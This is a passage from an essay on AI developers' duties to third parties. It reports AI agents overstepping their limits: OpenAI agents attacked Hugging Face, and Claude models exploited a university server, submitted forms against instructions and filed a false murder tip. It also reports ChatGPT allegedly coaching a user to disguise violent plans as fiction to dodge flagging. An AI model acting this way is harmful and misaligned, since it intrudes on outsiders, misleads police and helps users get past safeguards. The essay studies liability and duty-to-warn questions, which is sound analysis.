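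Outsiders cannot easily check this part of the account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI limited the outside review to events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the preceding weeks, when the company might have prevented it.

### Anthropic's tests on outside websites

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests and stopped all such tests the same day. It found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. In October it published a further report, on ordinary tests and internal use. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* lists several cases. One model had used a flaw in a university's online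 research tool to run commands on the university's server. Another had submitted a form on a live website, although Anthropic had told it to stop before submitting. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies.

The case that drew the most attention involved a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model filled in the site's form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

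The tip went to the site's spam folder and never reached a detective. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police found no unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic described the effects of this and the other October cases as minimal, which seems correct. But Anthropic had done nothing to ensure that the police's spam filter would catch the message. If the filter had missed it, detectives might have wasted time on an invented witness or looked into an innocent person who fitted the description. On Hansson's view, those people could complain about the risk even though it did not harm them.

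The two companies took very different lengths of time to find out what had happened:

| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' first relevant act | 10 July | 18 July |
| Company identified the incident | 20 July | 28 September |
| Company had told the outsider | 21 July | 7 October |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 9 October |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the false tip and Anthropic's call, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the complaint is mainly about monitoring. By the end of July, Anthropic knew that its models had entered other people's systems during hacking tests, which was a good reason to check its other tests, although a single form is much harder to spot than an attack by 700 agents. The remaining nine days are also hard to justify, because the company already knew whom to call. It did at least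 stop the process that had produced the tip as soon as it discovered what had happened.

Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and began changing how it trains its models. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was probably the most useful step for third parties, because a model cannot submit anything to a website it cannot reach. Anthropic also built tools to detect and block such behaviour. They blocked every case in its report, but this is a weak test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

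### Who should pay

The intrusion into Hugging Face has led to at least two lawsuits against OpenAI. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brought one, which an OpenAI spokesperson called "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH. California brought another on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

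California's allegation is about fault, as are most accident claims. The victim must show that the other side was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the other side's activity caused the harm. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) lists it among three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. Such a rule could cover both Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police. It would be closer to strict liability if developers could not avoid liability by proving that they had been careful.

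One argument for strict liability is based on fairness. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people should pay for harm, even without fault, when they expose others to much greater risks than those others impose on them. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but a developer testing hacking agents endangers a website that poses no similar danger to the developer.

Another argument, from the economist Steven Shavell (1980), concerns incentives. Suppose a test is worth $120,000 to the developer and has a 2 per cent chance of doing $10 million of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $200,000. Better isolation would cost $150,000 and halve the risk, saving outsiders only $100,000 on average. A court applying a negligence standard may well decide that the isolation was not worth its cost. The developer then owes nothing, so it runs the test even though the expected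 damage exceeds the test's value. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $200,000 and would cancel the test.

Critics can change the example so that the test also produces safety information worth $500,000 to the rest of society. The test is then well worth running, but it would still be cancelled, because the developer would pay for all the damage and receive only part of the benefit. This is a real problem for safety testing, but it would be fairer for the public to subsidise valuable tests than to leave the cost with whichever website an agent happens to attack.

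The American judge Richard Posner gave a different reason for caution in a 1990 case about a chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable, because ordinary care would have prevented the leak and negligence law already encourages ordinary care. Ordinary care may also have been enough in OpenAI's case, since the company might have prevented the intrusion if its May observations had reached the right people. But a third party has to prove negligence, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Hugging Face did not even know who had attacked it until OpenAI told it.

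Neither rule works well for a disaster so large that the developer could not pay for it. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues for strict liability together with compulsory insurance. He would also let courts award extra damages in smaller cases where something much worse could easily have happened. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like such a case, since OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". However, a court would find it hard to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened.

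### Whom experts hold responsible

If creating a danger matters as much as these arguments suggest, we might expect people who study AI risks to give developers much of the responsibility for them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about this. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

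The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk they rated seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which counted as one group. Members of the public who are affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

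It is less clear what the experts agreed about, because each gave a single rating for responsibility, which the study defined as a combination of obligation (whether an actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (whether it causes or contributes to the harm). Suppose one expert would score a developer 5 for causal influence, 5 for capability and 2 for obligation, while another would score it 2, 5 and 5. If they average these scores, both will answer 4. Yet the first thinks the developer causes the risk but has little duty to address it, and the second thinks almost the opposite.

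Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these elements. Their introduction also describes causal influence differently, as belonging to whoever allows the harm by failing to act. By that description, both the runner and the walker at the pond have causal influence. The ratings therefore cannot show whether experts think developers have special duties because they create dangers or because they are well placed to prevent them.

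The experts' comments suggest that the same high rating can rest on different reasons. One held developers primarily responsible because "they decide the model design", a reason based on their control over the source of the danger. Another wrote that it "ultimately falls on" governments to protect the public, a reason based on governments' role. The panel was also not a neutral sample, since some experts had nominated themselves and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Even a representative survey could not establish that an obligation exists, because it would record only what experts believe about it.

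In a follow-up, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies publicly acknowledge the risks that the experts had assigned to them. They searched 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the top 100, 32 per cent acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Companies that the experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to mention it.

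Thirteen of the top 100 companies developed general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems will act against the goals of their designers or users. The July intrusion illustrates misalignment. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, so some companies may have changed what they say since then.

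A company may also work hard on misalignment without writing about it in its annual report, or write about it and do nothing. The results don't cover OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither was publicly listed when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample. Both companies have since described in detail how their own agents acted against their instructions. Both gave these accounts after the agents had reached other people's computers.

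## Knowing of a threat: when a developer must warn

People occasionally tell a chatbot about a plan to kill someone, and the developer may then learn of a danger it did nothing to create. Someone in a bar who knows that a stranger's drink is poisoned has a duty to warn the stranger, no matter who poisoned it. A developer is less certain of the danger, because it has only a conversation, which might come from a murderer or from a novelist. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide what to do about one such conversation, and a federal court in California is now hearing claims that it decided wrongly.

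### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia. About a dozen employees then reviewed her messages about gun violence, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). The company banned the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened another account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting, when her name became public.

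On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant, and then herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured. The victims count as third parties here because their claim to protection doesn't depend on whether any of them used ChatGPT.

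Two weeks later, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that in June the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the same account if it were discovered today. This significant but limited concession implies that OpenAI now thinks its old threshold was too high, but not that anyone misapplied it at the time.

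In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in a public letter for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Within days, victims and their families had filed seven lawsuits. Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more on 2 September. Eby blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On 21 September the province sued too, alleging negligence and an unsafe product. It also wants OpenAI to pay for a new school.

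Both sides agree that OpenAI flagged the account, had people review it, banned it and did not call the police. They disagree about most of what happened in between:

| | Plaintiffs allege | OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| What the messages showed in June 2025 | A credible threat of gun violence against real people | No credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided not to tell the police | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane had no part in it, and the investigators do not report to him |
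| Why | To protect the company's reputation | The case did not meet the threshold |

The plaintiffs also allege that the safety team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that company leaders overruled it. The details vary by source. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) mentions two employees who saw a credible threat. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the families' law firm, Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of the dozen or so reviewers wanted to contact the police.

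The claim about Lehane is weaker. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a complaint that makes it "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they believe something but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim "absolutely false" and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. No court has yet decided who is right. The answer matters more for the reputations of the people involved than for whether OpenAI had a duty, because whoever made the decision made it on the company's behalf.

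On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The court is due to unseal the logs on 8 December. For now, much of what outsiders know about them comes from the American magazine Mother Jones. According to Global News's summary of that reporting, OpenAI banned the original account after Van Rootselaar discussed attacking a famous shopping mall, and ChatGPT later advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that nobody would flag her again. If that is accurate, OpenAI's own product helped her get around its safeguards, and the company's duty would come from that help as well as from what it knew.

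Corley has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. On 17 December she will hear OpenAI's argument that the cases belong in British Columbia. OpenAI says the cases raise questions about the province's policing, schools, gun laws and mental-health care (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's records of its review, is in the United States (Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

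### The Tarasoff case

The legal argument goes back to a murder in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational, and the head of psychiatry then told the staff not to try again to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar stopped therapy, and he killed her about two months after making the threat.

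American courts seldom require anyone to rescue a stranger, but they make another exception for people who have a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists have such a relationship with their patients. If a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

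In its 1974 decision in the same case, the court had called this a duty to warn. A duty to protect is wider, because a therapist might meet it by warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The psychologist had told the police, but the court still let the parents' claim against the therapists go ahead. The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

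The court limited the rule in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood but had not said which one. Within a day, he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because the offender had not threatened any identifiable person. California later passed a law with a similar limit for psychotherapists.

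### Whether a developer is like a therapist

Mark Stacey, the husband of a Tumbler Ridge victim, relied on the therapists' duty in a 29 October filing. OpenAI answered on 18 November in a motion to dismiss all 41 lawsuits it then faced. According to Infobae, OpenAI argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots.

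The licence argument may well succeed in court. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says that under current law a chatbot does not have the special relationship with its users that a therapist has with patients (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). But courts can recognise new special relationships. In 2018, California's Supreme Court recognised one between universities and their students, in a case where a student had stabbed a classmate in a laboratory.

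As a moral argument, the point is much weaker. If a customer tells a barber in earnest that he is going to shoot people at a school, the barber should call the police, even without a licence to practise psychology. The general duty of rescue already covers such a case, because a call takes little effort and may save lives. A licence does give some reason to trust its holder's judgement that the threat is serious.

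Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, points out that therapists train to assess threats and answer to strict professional standards, while AI companies lack that expertise and accountability. Without a profession of chat reviewers, it is hard to say what a competent reviewer should have concluded from Van Rootselaar's messages.

Stanley Mosk, one of the judges in *Tarasoff*, also doubted that psychiatrists could predict violence reliably, so he would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually concluded that a patient was dangerous. On his version, much depends on whether OpenAI's reviewers actually judged the threat credible. If they did, the company cannot argue that such judgements are too difficult to expect of it, because its own staff had already made one.

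OpenAI also says that it could not have identified the victims. According to its motion, none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and from November 2025 Van Rootselaar sent ChatGPT about three messages a day, down from about 30. The province and the school district put the full history at more than 29,000 messages, and it isn't clear how the two counts relate. Under *Thompson*, being unable to identify the victims could be a strong defence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a different complaint against OpenAI that is closer to *Tarasoff*, because it concerns harmful conduct "directed at identifiable individuals".

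Requiring an identifiable victim makes sense for warnings to potential victims, since a developer can't usefully warn every family in British Columbia. It makes less sense for reports to the police, who can visit the person who made the threat without knowing whom that person might attack. If Mother Jones is right about the mall, a warning to the mall would have done nothing for the children at the school, while a report about Van Rootselaar might have protected people at both places. For a report to the police, we should ask whether the developer can identify the likely attacker. OpenAI could evidently match Van Rootselaar's name to an account once the name was public, so it probably had something useful to give the police in June.

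A therapist can also do more than a developer. The therapist can see the patient again, ask questions and sometimes have the patient admitted to hospital. OpenAI could only ban the account. The ban stopped its product from helping Van Rootselaar for a while, but it didn't make her less dangerous, and once she had another account, the company no longer knew what she was writing. Poddar's therapists similarly lost contact with him after the police questioned him. A ban without a report can therefore leave strangers worse off than continued monitoring would.

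The largest difference between a therapist and a developer is how many people each deals with. A therapist may see a few dozen patients and knows each of them, while a developer scans the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, almost none of whom are planning to hurt anybody.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a developer has a billion users, and that 100 of them are planning a killing. Its automated system detects 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the other users. (These figures are invented, and a real system would probably do worse.) The system will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is planning a killing.

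A company shouldn't send all of these alarms to the police, so people have to review them first. If each review takes half an hour, 100,000 alarms a year would require about 30 full-time reviewers, which a large developer can easily afford. If the reviewers pass on 90 per cent of the real cases and dismiss 99 per cent of the false ones, the police would receive about 89 reports about planners and 1,000 about innocent people. About 8 per cent of the reports would then be real.

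The reviewers could also be more lenient or stricter. In the table below, lenient reviewers forward 98 per cent of real cases and dismiss 95 per cent of false ones, while strict reviewers forward 60 per cent of real cases and dismiss 99.99 per cent of false ones.

| Review | Planners reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are real | Planners not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
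| None | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Lenient | 97 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 3 |
| Moderate | 89 | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| Strict | 59 | 10 | 86% | 41 |

Strict reviewers are nearly always right when they call the police, but they leave 41 planners unreported. If one of those 41 kills somebody, we will learn that a reviewer read the messages and did nothing, and it will look like obvious negligence. We will not see the thousands of similar conversations that led to no violence. This is a reason to be cautious about judging OpenAI's June 2025 decision by what happened in February. This defence would be much weaker if trained reviewers had picked out this case as one of the few that deserved a report.

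Whether 8 per cent is good enough depends on how the police respond to reports. With moderate review, there are about 11 mistaken reports for every real one. If the police prevent an attack in a quarter of the real cases, there are about 45 mistaken reports for each attack prevented. Forty-five awkward conversations on a doorstep seem justified if they prevent a school shooting, but 45 armed raids are much harder to justify, especially if some of the people inside are suicidal or own guns.

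The 8 per cent is also only an average. Some of those 1,089 reports might have an even chance of being real, and others one chance in 500. A company could send the strongest cases to the police at once and keep watching the weakest.

OpenAI's current place in this table is unclear. In a post of 30 October, the company said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no baseline, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the company did not break the figure down by place or outcome. Two hundred referrals might include 170 real threats or four. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and the most useful number it could include is the share of referrals that the police found to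 be serious.

OpenAI reports suspected child abuse far more often than threats of violence. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it. An abusive image is also usually evidence that a crime has already happened, while a violent conversation is at most evidence that someone might commit one.

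### Credible and imminent

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the day before the April lawsuits, describes how the company decides whether to tell the police about a user. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context. Reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. In that investigation, staff assess the risk using structured criteria and consult mental-health experts about difficult cases. The company tells the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It no longer requires the user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time.

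Requiring a threat to be credible is sensible, but it is less obvious why the threat should also have to be imminent. Criminal law generally allows people to use force in self-defence only against an imminent attack, because if there is time, they can call the police instead. That reasoning supports calling the police early. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so an attack was not imminent in June in any ordinary sense, and the police would have had plenty of time to investigate.

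A better reason to require imminence is that people change their minds. Someone who writes in June about a massacre may have forgotten it by August, and a threat with no date is weaker evidence of a real plan. But this makes imminence one sign of how likely an attack is, so a developer should weigh it together with other signs, such as access to guns or an earlier ban, and shouldn't exclude a case only because the threat isn't imminent. OpenAI's revised criteria seem to go some way towards this, although the company still uses the word "imminent".

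There may also be a legal reason. The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, restricts what providers may disclose about their users' messages but makes an exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life. OpenAI cited the act when it tried to keep the chat logs sealed. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

A company can also act without calling the police. OpenAI now notifies parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and says that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on hurting others. These steps harm innocent users much less than a police visit does, so they make sense at a lower level of suspicion. But a parent may be among the people in danger, as Van Rootselaar's mother was, and ending a chat does not alert anyone outside the company.

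### Privacy and mistaken reports

Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's groin because a nurse needed a picture for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the photograph as abuse, and the company reported him. The police obtained his emails, searches and location history before concluding that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore his account. A mistaken report can therefore harm an innocent person even when the police treat him fairly.

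Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a writer working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a credible threat shows up only in patterns across several sessions, so detecting one would mean keeping and analysing more of what people write. Mistakes in identifying threats of violence will also affect some users more than others. Chinmayi Sharma warns that biased training data could lead monitoring systems to flag members of minority groups more often. In some countries, a police report itself puts the user in serious danger, so a developer that applied the same rule everywhere might send a dissident's angry messages to the officials they were about.

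The oldest objection to *Tarasoff* is that the duty it created could increase violence. William Clark argued in his dissent that patients who fear disclosure will avoid therapy or hide their violent thoughts, so therapists will treat fewer dangerous people. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states that had adopted a mandatory duty to warn with those that had not, and found that the laws increased homicides by about 5 per cent. That is a surprisingly large effect for a rule that can only influence killers who might have seen a therapist, so other differences between the states may explain part of it. Even so, more reporting may not mean fewer deaths.

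Chatbot users may likewise stop confiding in ChatGPT, or move to a model that nobody monitors, if they expect the company to report them. How much this matters depends on whether confiding in a chatbot helps prevent violence. A therapist tries to talk a patient out of violence, but if a chatbot goes along with a user's violent fantasies, as the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT did, strangers lose little when that user stops confiding in it. Clark's objection will be stronger if chatbots become good at calming people down.

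These drawbacks justify limits on reporting, but not a policy of never reporting. Privacy gives people control over who knows their secrets, but it can hardly include a right to have others keep quiet about a murder they have good reason to expect. It does require the company to tell users in advance that it may send conversations to the police, and to send only as much as the police need.

### Loyalty to the user

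Another argument for silence depends on what the developer owes the user. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers can be fiduciaries of the people who use their AI assistants. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act for someone else, exercises judgement over interests central to that person's welfare, and must meet stricter standards than an ordinary seller. Lange thinks a developer gives this undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned. The user comes to rely on the assistant over months and cannot check how the developer is using its control.

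The duties that follow include loyalty, which means the developer must not subordinate the user's interests to its own "or to the interests of third parties". Taken literally, this seems to forbid the developer from reporting a user to the police to protect strangers.

It probably does not go that far. Lange calls these duties "decisive" but says that they are not absolute, and that other moral considerations may bear on how developers run their assistants. The duties of established fiduciaries also have limits. American lawyers owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, but the profession's model rules allow them to reveal a secret to prevent reasonably certain death. Loyalty governs how a fiduciary looks after the client's affairs. A client has no legitimate interest in killing people, so a lawyer who prevents a killing does not sacrifice any legitimate interest of the client.

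This answer works for the 89 planners but not for the 1,000 innocent people whom moderate reviewers report with them. Those users have a legitimate interest in being left alone, and the developer puts that interest at risk for the benefit of strangers. It can say only that it took reasonable care, and that each of them is also safer in a world where companies report serious threats. Loyalty therefore seems to require a higher threshold for reporting than a simple count of harms would. It also requires the company to correct its mistakes, for example by restoring an account once the police have cleared its owner.

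Lange's account creates a problem for OpenAI's defence in court. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist's duty to protect a stranger arose from the special relationship with the patient. If developers have a close relationship of trust with their users, they look more like therapists, which strengthens the case for a duty to third parties. A company therefore cannot easily argue that a warning would betray its users' trust while also arguing that its relationship with them is too distant to create a duty to warn.

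Lange also holds that a conflict of interest is a breach of loyalty whether or not it leads to a bad decision. A trustee who invests trust money in her own business has done wrong even if the investment succeeds. We can apply this test to decisions about reporting, where the company's interests may favor either silence or reporting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept quiet to avoid bad publicity. After 41 lawsuits, it may instead be tempted to report doubtful cases to avoid blame later. Either motive would be a poor guide to how dangerous a user is, which is a good reason to keep the people responsible for publicity and litigation out of the decision.

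### Whether a company can escape by not looking

Counting only actual knowledge would reward a developer for staying ignorant of threats, just as it would for dangers the developer creates itself. OpenAI can be accused of ignoring Van Rootselaar's messages only because it scanned them. In a separate case, over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

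The philosopher Holly Smith examined this kind of ignorance in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), using the example of a doctor who harms a baby with an outdated treatment because he did not read the journal that would have warned him. He does his best by what he knows when he treats the baby, but he was wrong to leave himself ignorant by not reading the journal. *Tarasoff* similarly makes a therapist liable for what he should have determined as well as for what he did determine.

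But ignorance isn't always blameworthy. The post office doesn't open letters to search for murder plots, and most of us are glad it doesn't. A company that offers encrypted messaging can't read what its customers write, but it gives up that knowledge openly and in order to protect them. A developer that switched off its monitoring because its lawyers feared what it might find would not have that excuse, even if it knew just as little.

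A developer also differs from the post office because its own model writes half of the conversation. It has to check what the model tells people to know whether the model is explaining how to build a bomb. The duty not to contribute to harm would give it this reason to check even if nobody had a duty to warn. Lange argues that the duty of care also requires a developer to find out about harms to users that build up slowly, such as growing delusions, and that a developer that could detect them and doesn't is already in breach. He admits that this obligation gives the company power over its users, because it has to observe them more closely.

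A developer that monitors conversations for either of these reasons will sometimes find a threat to a stranger. Like the remote camera used by David Miller's drone operator, monitoring puts the developer in a position to carry out the duty of rescue but doesn't create that duty. A company that finds a threat cannot ignore it on the ground that it was looking for something else, though this doesn't mean it must search every conversation for threats to strangers.

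Developers that publish their models for download will never see users' conversations, so they cannot have a duty to report threats made there. They have to meet any duties they have to third parties before release, mainly by training the model not to help with an attack and by testing how easily users can undo that training.

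## Accounts that assign protection to the state

In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI points to British Columbia's laws and public services. A developer could go further and say that protecting the public is the government's job, however much the company knows or can do. Several philosophers defend a version of this reply. On a state-centred account, states hold the primary duty to protect people, and companies and other agents mainly have to comply with the rules states make.

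### What a state can do that a company cannot

Suppose 100 towns have the flawed control software. A state can pay for the repairs from taxes, so the cost doesn't fall on whichever company is most willing to help. It can decide which towns come first and order reluctant firms to take part. If it chooses badly, voters can remove the government. A developer cannot tax people or order other firms to help, and it answers mainly to its owners.

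A state can also authorise acts that would otherwise be wrong. In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, Athol Williams (2018) imagines a small crowd outside a burning building. If one of them is a firefighter, we expect him to go in first, because society has trained and equipped him to do this. Society also lets him speed through traffic to get there. Similarly, a national security agency may have legal authority to enter the network of a town's waterworks and repair it without waiting for consent. A developer that did this on its own initiative would be breaking in, even if it meant well.

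Another argument appeals to freedom. John Rawls distinguished public institutions, which must secure justice for everyone, from private associations, which people join to pursue their own aims. Laura Valentini, in *Human Rights, the Political View, and Transnational Corporations*, illustrates this with an example based on Chiara Cordelli's work. If we made a women's association admit men because public institutions must not discriminate, we would defeat its purpose. Similarly, people who start a company to build AI should perhaps be free to do that, as long as they pay their taxes and obey the law.

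This argument, like Miklós and Tanyi's division of labour, is fairly convincing when the state does its part, because a company that pays taxes and obeys good laws already helps to protect the towns.

### The political view of human rights

Many philosophers think people hold human rights against every agent capable of respecting or securing them, including companies. Valentini calls this the orthodox view. In the "political" view, people hold human rights only against political agents. In this view, each state has primary duties to its own citizens, and the international community has secondary duties to everyone if a state fails.

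Rawls, Charles Beitz and Joseph Raz all hold views of this kind. Rawls derives human rights from principles that different societies could share. Beitz stresses that violations are a matter of international concern, while Raz stresses that they weaken a state's claim to be left alone.

Some defenders of the political view point out that human rights practice is mostly about states. Valentini finds this unconvincing, since the practice might be mistaken, and looks for a moral reason to single out states. She starts from the maxim "ought implies can" and from the special way human rights violations seem wrong. Foreign governments don't usually protest when a robber kills someone in a well-run country, but they may well protest when a state official executes a political protester. Both victims had a right to life, so the difference must lie in who killed them.

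Valentini explains this by saying that states have both capacity and what she calls the "authority-plus-sovereignty package". A state has authority because people generally accept that it may rule its citizens and that they should obey. It has sovereignty because outsiders are not supposed to interfere. Valentini thinks these privileges are legitimate only if the state secures the basic rights of the people it rules. When it kills or neglects them, it misuses power that it holds on their behalf, and it can no longer demand that outsiders not interfere. She compares this to a parent who neglects a child. A stranger might also have failed to feed the child, but the parent had a special duty to feed the child and a special right to do so without interference.

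She uses Bill Gates to show why capacity is not enough. Gates may be rich enough to give everyone in a small village food, shelter and sanitation, but if he doesn't, we would not normally say that he is violating the villagers' human rights. We probably would say that of their own government if it could provide these things and ignored the village, because the government, unlike Gates, rules the village.

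This is a good argument against deriving a primary duty from the capacity principle, but it does not show that Gates owes the villagers nothing. If he visited the village, learned that somebody had poisoned the well, and left without telling anyone, we would condemn him severely, even if "human rights violator" is the wrong name for him. Valentini herself thinks that when parents neglect a child, other people should help if the burden on them is reasonable, though they need not do as much as the parents should have.

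The political view therefore concerns one especially demanding kind of duty. It gives an AI developer good grounds to deny a duty to guarantee everyone's water supply, but it doesn't excuse the developer from telling the towns about a flaw.

### O'Neill on weak and unjust states

Much of this debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In *Agents of Justice* (2001), she observes that theories of global justice often treat states as the "primary agents" of justice and everyone else as "secondary agents". As Williams explains the terms, primary agents can determine how to put principles of justice into practice within some domain, such as a country, and secondary agents contribute by doing what primary agents demand. In our example, the state would decide how companies must report dangerous flaws, and the developer would report them that way.

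O'Neill argues that this scheme runs into difficulty when states are unjust or weak. A company that follows an unjust state's rules could be helping to commit an injustice. A weak state, even a well-intentioned one, may be able to enforce hardly any rules, so a company can comply with everything it requires and still leave people unprotected. O'Neill thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to weak states and to what other agents can contribute there.

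In a later chapter, *Global justice* (2004), she adds that states are badly placed to secure justice abroad, because their main responsibilities are to themselves and their inhabitants. The states that have done so, such as Rome and Britain, were generally empires. This matters for AI because a developer may be in one country, the attacker in another and the waterworks in a third. The developer's government has the most power over the developer but may have little interest in protecting a foreign town.

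According to Williams, O'Neill still considers states the best primary agents available, but rejects the idea that companies can only seek profit, since their aims are often diverse and they can use their considerable influence for or against justice. Williams also reports Simon Caney's suggestion to speak of roles instead of fixed types of agent. On this view, a developer might be a secondary agent in a country with good AI laws and have to do more in a country without any.

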